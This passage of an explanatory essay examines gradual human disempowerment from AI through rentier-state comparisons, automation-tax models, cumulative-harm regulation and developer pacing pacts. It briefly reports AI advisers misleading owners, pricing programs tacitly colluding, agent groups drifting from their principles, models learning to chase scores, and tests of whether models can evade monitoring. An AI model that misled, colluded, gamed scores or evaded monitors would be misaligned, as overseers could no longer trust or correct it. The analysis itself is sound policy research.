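Before the change, schools pay for themselves and power stations don't. Afterwards the reverse is true, so an official who compares returns honestly will recommend the power stations. The strike used to stop all production and cost the treasury a full month's revenue, but now it costs less than a tenth of a month's revenue, assuming that automated companies can run without the strikers. The government is 55% richer and can afford to be generous, but it loses less by ignoring people.

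If the government keeps choosing power stations over schools, the next generation is less educated and earns less, which makes schools look like an even worse investment. Companies now pay 90% of taxes, so ministers worry more about a few of them threatening to move abroad than about a protest march. If the police and army also need fewer people, there are fewer officers who could refuse an order.

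The table leaves out elections. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, seldom strike and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments try hard to please them because they vote. So a group can keep its influence without being economically useful, at least while the voting system is secure. But pensioners have working children who would be angry on their behalf, and they won their pensions when they were workers. No democracy has yet had a majority of citizens whose work nobody needed.

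### What happened in states that live on oil

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get their income from a resource instead of from taxing their citizens' work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, "The Intelligence Curse", that makes this comparison. Rulers who can sell oil have less reason to educate people or allow them freedom, and the same might be true of rulers who can tax AI.

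*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent part of their oil income on jobs and services. In the usual theory of rentier states, rulers use such spending to keep people quiet, so the predicted danger is that people live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

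"Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because many oil states in the Middle East had autocratic rulers before anyone found oil there. Something older might explain both their politics and how they used the money.

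Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that oil's harm to democracy appears only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. In that decade, many governments took over the industry and its income.

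If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is whether the money reaches the rulers without passing through the public. AI income might not reach them that way. In the imaginary country, private companies earn the profits, and the government has to bargain with them for its share. That would make the government answerable to the companies, though not to most of its citizens.

Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Oil seems to have done more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn settled democracies into autocracies, which suggests that income from AI is most dangerous where people already have little political power. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace those too, so the comparison could understate the risk as easily as exaggerate it.

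### Could people stop it?

The argument holds only if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, including governing, and people hand that work over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it, and dependence on AI doesn't necessarily put them in that position. A country could let AI run its tax office for decades and still be able to vote for a different system, provided that someone could build one.

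So far, the first condition looks more likely than the second. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that closed models succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. But when Federal Reserve staff looked at business use of AI, most firms were using it little or not at all.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see that delay as normal. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes what a technology can do from how fast people reorganise their work around it. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, with more and more people employed to direct and check it. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, agrees in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable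 nor Sufficient* (2026) that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, but argues that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives.

Slow spread of AI also doesn't contradict Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on speed. More time helps people notice and respond, but a change that takes forty years may never seem urgent in any single year. The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that people will keep the job of controlling AI. Competition protects human influence if firms that check their AI do better than firms that don't, but removes it if checking slows firms down and rarely finds problems.

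Owners are another obstacle to everyone losing power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their reason to care about citizens, and that power may then concentrate in a few capital owners, executives and officials. But it finds little argument that those few would also lose power, unless AI systems stopped doing what these people wanted. A shareholder who lets AI run a company can still keep the right to dismiss its managers, and has strong selfish reasons to keep it.

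Christiano imagined that owners might still lose control if advisers misled them about what their money was achieving, even while they held shares in very profitable companies. That requires dishonest or badly designed advisers, but competition could also constrain owners who understand everything. An owner who thinks automation has gone too far can stop it in one company, but will lose customers to a rival. The owner controls the company but not the overall outcome, just as each driver on Braess's roads controls only their own route.

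For most people, the disagreement may matter less than it seems, because they lose control whether it passes to a thousand owners or to nobody in particular. But it matters a great deal for the remedy, because a thousand owners could still be persuaded, taxed or voted against.

Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly react, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that make things worse but leave out those that counteract them. English textile workers broke machines that threatened their livelihoods in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The European Union regulates labour and AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government controls AI more tightly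 than either, so Jedlička doubts that any loss of influence would happen everywhere at once.

Some of this history supports the other side. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the screenwriters could strike because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, so the strongest states could end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. But their prediction of a "global and permanent" loss requires resistance to fail in every country and every generation, which is a lot to infer from incentives alone.

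AI could also help people resist. Suppose a landlord wrongly charges 2,000 tenants $200 each, and a lawyer charges $500 to review a case. No tenant complains, and the landlord keeps $400,000. If an AI system can prepare a sound complaint for $5, every tenant has a reason to file one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates to represent people's interests and better tools for collective bargaining.

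The landlord can buy AI as well. A reader commenting on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that richer people can afford smarter, faster and more numerous systems, and that careless people can let theirs act with less supervision. Making complaints easier to file can also defeat their purpose. Großmann notes that public bodies have relied on the effort of sending in hundreds of comments or applications to limit how many they receive, and AI can remove that effort. If the tribunal has staff to hear 300 complaints a year and receives 20,000, the tenants may wait longer than before.

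### Would it help if every AI system served its user faithfully?

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which usually means that a system does what its user or developer intends. Suppose this research succeeded completely, and ten companies each had an AI adviser that pursued only that company's goals. Each company can spend $1 million on lobbying for a favour worth $3 million to itself, and each favour costs every other company $500,000 in higher taxes or lost business.

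A faithful adviser recommends lobbying, because lobbying leaves its company $2 million better off whatever the others do. When all ten companies follow that advice, each gains $2 million from its own favour and loses $4.5 million from the other nine companies' favours, so each ends up $2.5 million worse off. Without AI, some companies might not have known how to lobby, or might have thought it too much trouble, so better advisers make it more likely that every company ends up worse off.

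The advisers could perhaps negotiate a pact and check that everyone kept to it, which would be an improvement over human managers. But agents that cooperate well on behalf of their owners may do so at other people's expense, as the pricing programs did when they learned not to undercut each other.

Großmann argues more generally that alignment doesn't compose, meaning that systems that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. He cites several recent experiments. In one by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform could lead a whole population of agents to the opposite of the opinion each held when alone. Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, and found that organisations of several agents reached business goals better than single agents did but kept to the principles less well. Bajaj and colleagues found that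 changing only the order in which agents spoke to one another could substantially change the group's decision.

Großmann admits that none of these studies showed that the single agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies also define alignment differently, so together they don't measure a single effect. The lobbying example doesn't need evidence of perfect alignment, because it assumes that each adviser is perfect.

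If alignment instead meant acting in everyone's interest, a good adviser would refuse to lobby and the problem would go away. Part of the dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics is about which meaning of alignment each side has in mind. But companies have less reason to buy an adviser that puts the public first, and Großmann doubts that anyone could specify the target. People's values conflict and change, and AI may change them. If daily contact with AI makes people more comfortable with leaving decisions to it, a system could satisfy its users perfectly because they had come to expect less say.

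*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the change could begin before AI works alone. People will probably first have to compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assisted workers win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less than if they worked alone, important work could drift away from what people care about while there is still a person in every job. The paper offers this as a possibility and doesn't measure it across an economy.

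A group of aligned agents may behave well, but its members' alignment doesn't guarantee that. Changing the agents' surroundings can also improve the group without changing the agents themselves, as happened in the freight simulation when they could see how much room each haulage company had left.

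## Why do ordinary safeguards miss these harms, and what could catch them?

Courts, regulators and competition authorities mostly judge one decision, product or agreement at a time. They can judge each one correctly and still miss a harm that many decisions cause together.

Suppose forty employers in a town each replace a few staff with AI, and a restaurant loses so many customers that it closes. To win damages, the owner would have to show which employer caused the loss, and each could truthfully reply that the restaurant would have closed even if it had kept its own staff. Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, without knowing whose pills had harmed them. Each company could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market.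 That rule wouldn't help the restaurant owner, because the DES makers were accused of selling a dangerous drug, while the forty employers did nothing unlawful.

Product reviews miss these harms for a different reason. A regulator reviewing a medical AI system checks whether it works in a trial. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, results looked better on days with AI than on days without it, and only the centres' older records suggested that doctors had become worse at working alone. Someone auditing one employer's hiring model likewise has no reason to ask how many other employers use it.

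Competition law targets agreements between firms, so it is hard to apply to pricing programs that keep prices high without one. It could also block a remedy for the layoff trap. All seven firms would earn more if they agreed to automate less, but a competition authority might well treat that agreement as illegal.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from the roads. By the time people know a technology's effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

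Collingridge advised people to rely less on prediction and prefer choices that are cheap to correct. Suppose a benefits office hands its casework to AI. Keeping a few caseworkers with up-to-date skills costs $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years. If the system turns out badly, going back to human casework costs $30 million with them and $100 million without them. The better choice depends on the chance of that happening, which nobody knows when the office has to decide. At 20%, keeping them costs $16 million on average and letting them go costs $20 million. At 10%, the figures are $13 million and $10 million, so the office should let them go.

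The dilemma doesn't always hold. In 1983, long before most of today's systems existed, Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills. Within about ten years of the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, rich countries had stopped producing most of them, although refrigerators and air conditioners had depended on them for decades. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

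Once a technology is locked in, a small change in prices may not be enough to move people off it. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) models this with a game similar to this one. Two hospitals share an old record format that is worth 3 a year to each of them. If both moved to a new format, each would get 5, but a hospital that moved alone would get 1, so neither moves. A subsidy of 1 for the new format doesn't change this, because a hospital moving alone would still get only 2. If the government bans the old format, both hospitals move and are better off.

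The result assumes that people keep doing what they have been doing as long as nobody would gain by changing alone. Even under that assumption, a subsidy of more than 2 would also work, and the government could end it once both hospitals had moved. A ban is most useful where no reasonable subsidy would be enough. In 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The government moved everyone to the right overnight in September 1967, a change that no driver could safely have made alone. But if a government is wrong about the new option, banning the old one will lock people into the mistake.

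### Changing what automation pays

The layoff trap is harder to escape, because each firm would go back to automating more even after agreeing to automate less. Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies by whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more position. In the example with seven firms, that gain is $35,000 in savings, minus the cost of fitting the AI in and the $2,500 in sales the firm itself loses. Its rivals together lose another $15,000 in sales.

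A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not AI has replaced them. Firms sell more, but automating the next position still saves each firm $35,000 and loses it $2,500, so they still automate 65% of positions. The extra sales could even widen the gap by attracting new firms, since each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the other six firms automate 65% of positions, a firm earns $2,250 more per position by automating 65% than by stopping at 35%. A 25% profit tax cuts that gain to about $1,690, so the firm still earns more by automating 65%. Both policies can help people who lose their jobs, and Falk and Tsoukalas recommend basic income alongside other measures, but neither slows automation in their model.

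Retraining narrows the gap because displaced workers who find better jobs spend more. Sharing profits with workers also narrows it a little. The only remedy that closes the gap is a tax on each automated position equal to the loss that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With ℓ at 0.35 of a year's wage and seven firms, the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 of a year's wage, or $15,000 a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example.

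| Remedy | Positions firms automate | Best rate for the firms jointly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 25% tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Half of all profits go to workers | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Retraining raises recovered pay from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tax of $15,000 per automated position | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining works mostly by making automation less harmful. Firms automate slightly more than before, but the jointly best rate of automation rises much more. The tax needed to close the remaining gap between the two rates falls to about $8,600, so a government that spent the tax revenue on retraining could lower the tax over time.

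A tax on each automated position requires someone to count those positions. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could do this with payroll records and audits of what firms buy. This might work for layoffs, but much of the change in the American job market seems to come from firms hiring fewer people. A new company that uses AI from the start also has no replaced workers to count.

Governments have more experience with changing existing taxes. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the older debate about robot taxes was about whether tax systems already favour machines over people. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, changed a tax credit for investing in automation.

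Firms might also respond to a tax by moving their AI work abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that this objection applies to an American tax on AI providers, because customers could switch to foreign providers. It applies much less to a tax in a country that imports AI services and taxes the value they produce there.

The size of the tax matters as much as its design. Suppose workers spend 2% of their income on their industry's products instead of half. The right tax would then be $600. With no tax, the firms would automate too much and lose less than $4 per position. A $15,000 tax would make them automate too little and cost them about $2,070 per position. In this model, a tax does more good than harm only if it is less than twice the right amount. Workers would keep more jobs under the larger tax, but at the firms' expense, so the tax would no longer benefit everyone.

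### Less accurate advice, or better sharing

A similar choice arises with shared knowledge, which can shrink when accurate AI advice leaves people with little reason to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a government could prevent this knowledge from collapsing by deliberately making the advice less accurate. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy as a temporary moratorium on the AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

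The earlier example of a community of a million people shows why one stage may not be enough. People there did best when the AI advice was right 87% of the time. But if their general knowledge had already fallen below 16%, the tipping point for that accuracy, it would keep shrinking even under the cap. Without AI, the tipping point is close to zero, so a moratorium would let knowledge recover until the community could safely use capped advice.

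Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could do this. No developer wants to make its own product worse, and countries would have to agree on a limit and check one another. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so regulators would struggle to define what they were capping. Kallel and El Louadi think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, are more realistic. Another objection is ethical, since a doctor who deliberately blurred a patient's advice to protect the medical knowledge of future doctors would be harming that patient.

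Public forums, open repositories and professional networks avoid these problems by pooling what people learn. A larger stock of knowledge also gives people more reason to learn. But the protection grows slowly with the size of the community, so if AI improves quickly, pooling may only delay the problems.

It also matters who does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* finds that local systems do better than a single global one, so a chatbot that summarised everything for everyone would be a poor substitute for many specialised archives.

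### Two fields that already add up small acts

Environmental regulators faced this problem decades ago. If ten farms each ask to take 3% of a river's summer flow, a regulator who studies each request alone may approve them all, and the river loses 30% of that flow.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, federal regulations required agencies to consider a project together with other past, present and foreseeable ones, because harm can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

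Requiring agencies to study combined effects sometimes changed what they did. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the Bureau of Land Management's reviews of two timber sales in Oregon because the agency hadn't properly studied their effect together with other logging in the same watershed. But the law requires only a study, so an agency that finds serious combined harm can still approve the project. The studies are also slow. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average.

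Most of the federal requirement is now gone. The Council removed it in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its regulations in 2025. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line would serve, because those were separate projects. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) still requires agencies to consider related proposals together when they are pending at the same time. Some states go further. A 2020 New Jersey law usually requires regulators to refuse a new incinerator or similar plant that would add to an already unequal burden of pollution in a poor or minority neighbourhood.

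Limits on total harm have achieved more than studies of it. In 1990 Congress capped the combined sulphur dioxide emissions of American power plants and let the plants trade permits. Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons that year to about 8.9 million in 2007, though cheaper transport of low-sulphur coal caused part of the drop. Each plant's emissions could be measured in tons and added up, but nobody has a unit that would let a regulator do the same for harms from AI, such as lost skills at one firm and narrower hiring at another.

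Financial regulators learned to look at the banking system as a whole because rules that protect one bank can endanger all of them. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded partly with £5 billion of its own money, and a rule says its own money must equal at least 5% of its assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has £99 billion of assets and only £4 billion of its own money. To meet the rule again, it must sell £19 billion of assets, leaving £80 billion.

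Selling assets makes one bank safer, but if every bank sells, prices fall. If prices fell another 1%, each bank would have £3.2 billion of its own money left and would have to sell another £15 billion. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, made this argument in 2000, but most governments acted on it only after the 2008 financial crisis.

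One result was a capital buffer that regulators raise in good times and lower in bad ones. A bank that had built up £7.5 billion of capital could lose £1 billion and still have a capital ratio of about 6.6%, so it wouldn't need to sell assets. The Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. It is harder to say how much extra lending the cut caused, because the government was also guaranteeing loans.

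Watching the whole system doesn't guarantee that anyone acts in time. British pension funds used borrowed money to hold more government bonds, which was a sensible way for each fund to match its assets to the pensions it owed. When bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, the funds needed cash and sold bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had examined this risk in 2018, but it still had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the selling. Afterwards regulators told the funds to keep enough in reserve to survive a much larger shock.

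Financial supervisors can do this because banks need a licence and must report what they hold. Most firms that use AI need no licence to do so, and no authority knows which model each of them uses.

### Checking where a system can end up

Bank regulators run stress tests to see how banks would fare in a bad year. In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) proposes a stricter check for AI systems. People first define the states that must never occur, such as the loss of all human oversight. A deployment counts as responsible only if no sequence of permitted steps can lead to one of those states. Computer scientists call this a reachability question.

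Basir uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when an event happens. Suppose a hospital has ten doctors who can read scans without AI, and decides it must always keep at least three. Each time a doctor retires, the hospital may give the work to AI if the AI is at least as accurate. Each decision passes this test, but after eight of them only two doctors remain, so the hospital can reach a state it had forbidden.

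The hospital can prevent this by adding a second place that holds seven permits. Each handover uses up one permit, and training a new doctor returns one. Once the permits run out, the rules don't allow another handover, however accurate the AI is. Basir would also have auditors track how close a system is to a forbidden state, which here means counting the remaining permits.

The method suits an organisation that controls all the relevant decisions, but a job market has no one to issue the permits. People must also agree on the forbidden states beforehand, which is hard if Collingridge was right that a technology's effects are difficult to predict early on. Basir's argument goes too far in assuming that the system will eventually reach any bad state it can reach. That follows only if the chance of getting there doesn't shrink toward zero over time, and some reachable states are so unlikely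 that blocking every path to them wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Promises between AI developers

AI developers face a similar problem among themselves. Under its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, a reason every other developer could also give.

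On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models so it could work on safety, even though this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether others had comparable standards. Shared limits would remove that disadvantage. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

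Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and notes that publishing its figures gave OpenAI's competitors useful information.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He used loss, a form of perplexity in which a lower value means better prediction. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of three OpenAI models. But perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve problems.

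| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He preferred a mix of checks, including outside auditors working inside the companies and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

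Outsiders can't yet verify any of these promises. Anthropic said in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new leading model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data, which would partly answer this objection.

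Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good practices can also spread through competition. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies often become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company also encourages others to race when it builds superintelligence as fast as it can.

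A pact among developers would control only how capable new models become, even if every developer kept it. It wouldn't stop forty employers from each replacing a few staff with a model already on sale.

### What the laws of late 2026 ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring someone to look at combined effects. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess "systemic risks", which include effects on society as a whole that can spread widely. But each developer assesses its own model, and the code of practice that most of them follow concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, also apply to one system at a time.

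California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A loss spread over thousands of separate decisions can't meet that definition, however large it is. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

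SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. If the law counts calculations the way Kaplan does, its requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to those models.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps concern each company's own controls. None of the four measures makes any authority responsible for assessing the combined effects of many models and many users.

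### When the cure costs more

Arrow's warning that a replacement for the market has drawbacks of its own applies to all these remedies. A full environmental review can take years, and a similar one for AI would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. In the Swedish screening trial, doctors with AI support found 1.4 more breast cancers per 1,000 women. If a country that screens a million women a year waited one more year to introduce it, that year's screening would find about 1,400 fewer cancers, though some of those might never have caused harm.

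Rules can also increase the concentration of power they are meant to prevent. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over millions of customers, while a small competitor can't. California and New York reduce this problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Even a sensible safeguard can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI. Without AI, they find adenomas in 28.4% of patients if they have kept in practice and 22.4% if they haven't. The hospital could switch the AI off for one patient in ten so that its doctors stay in practice. That would lower detection by about 0.8 points whenever the system was working and raise it by six points whenever it failed, so overall detection would improve only if the system was down more than about 12% of the time. The hospital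 might still be able to protect its doctors' skills without missing those adenomas by having them practise on recorded procedures, but only if the recordings teach them as much as real patients do.
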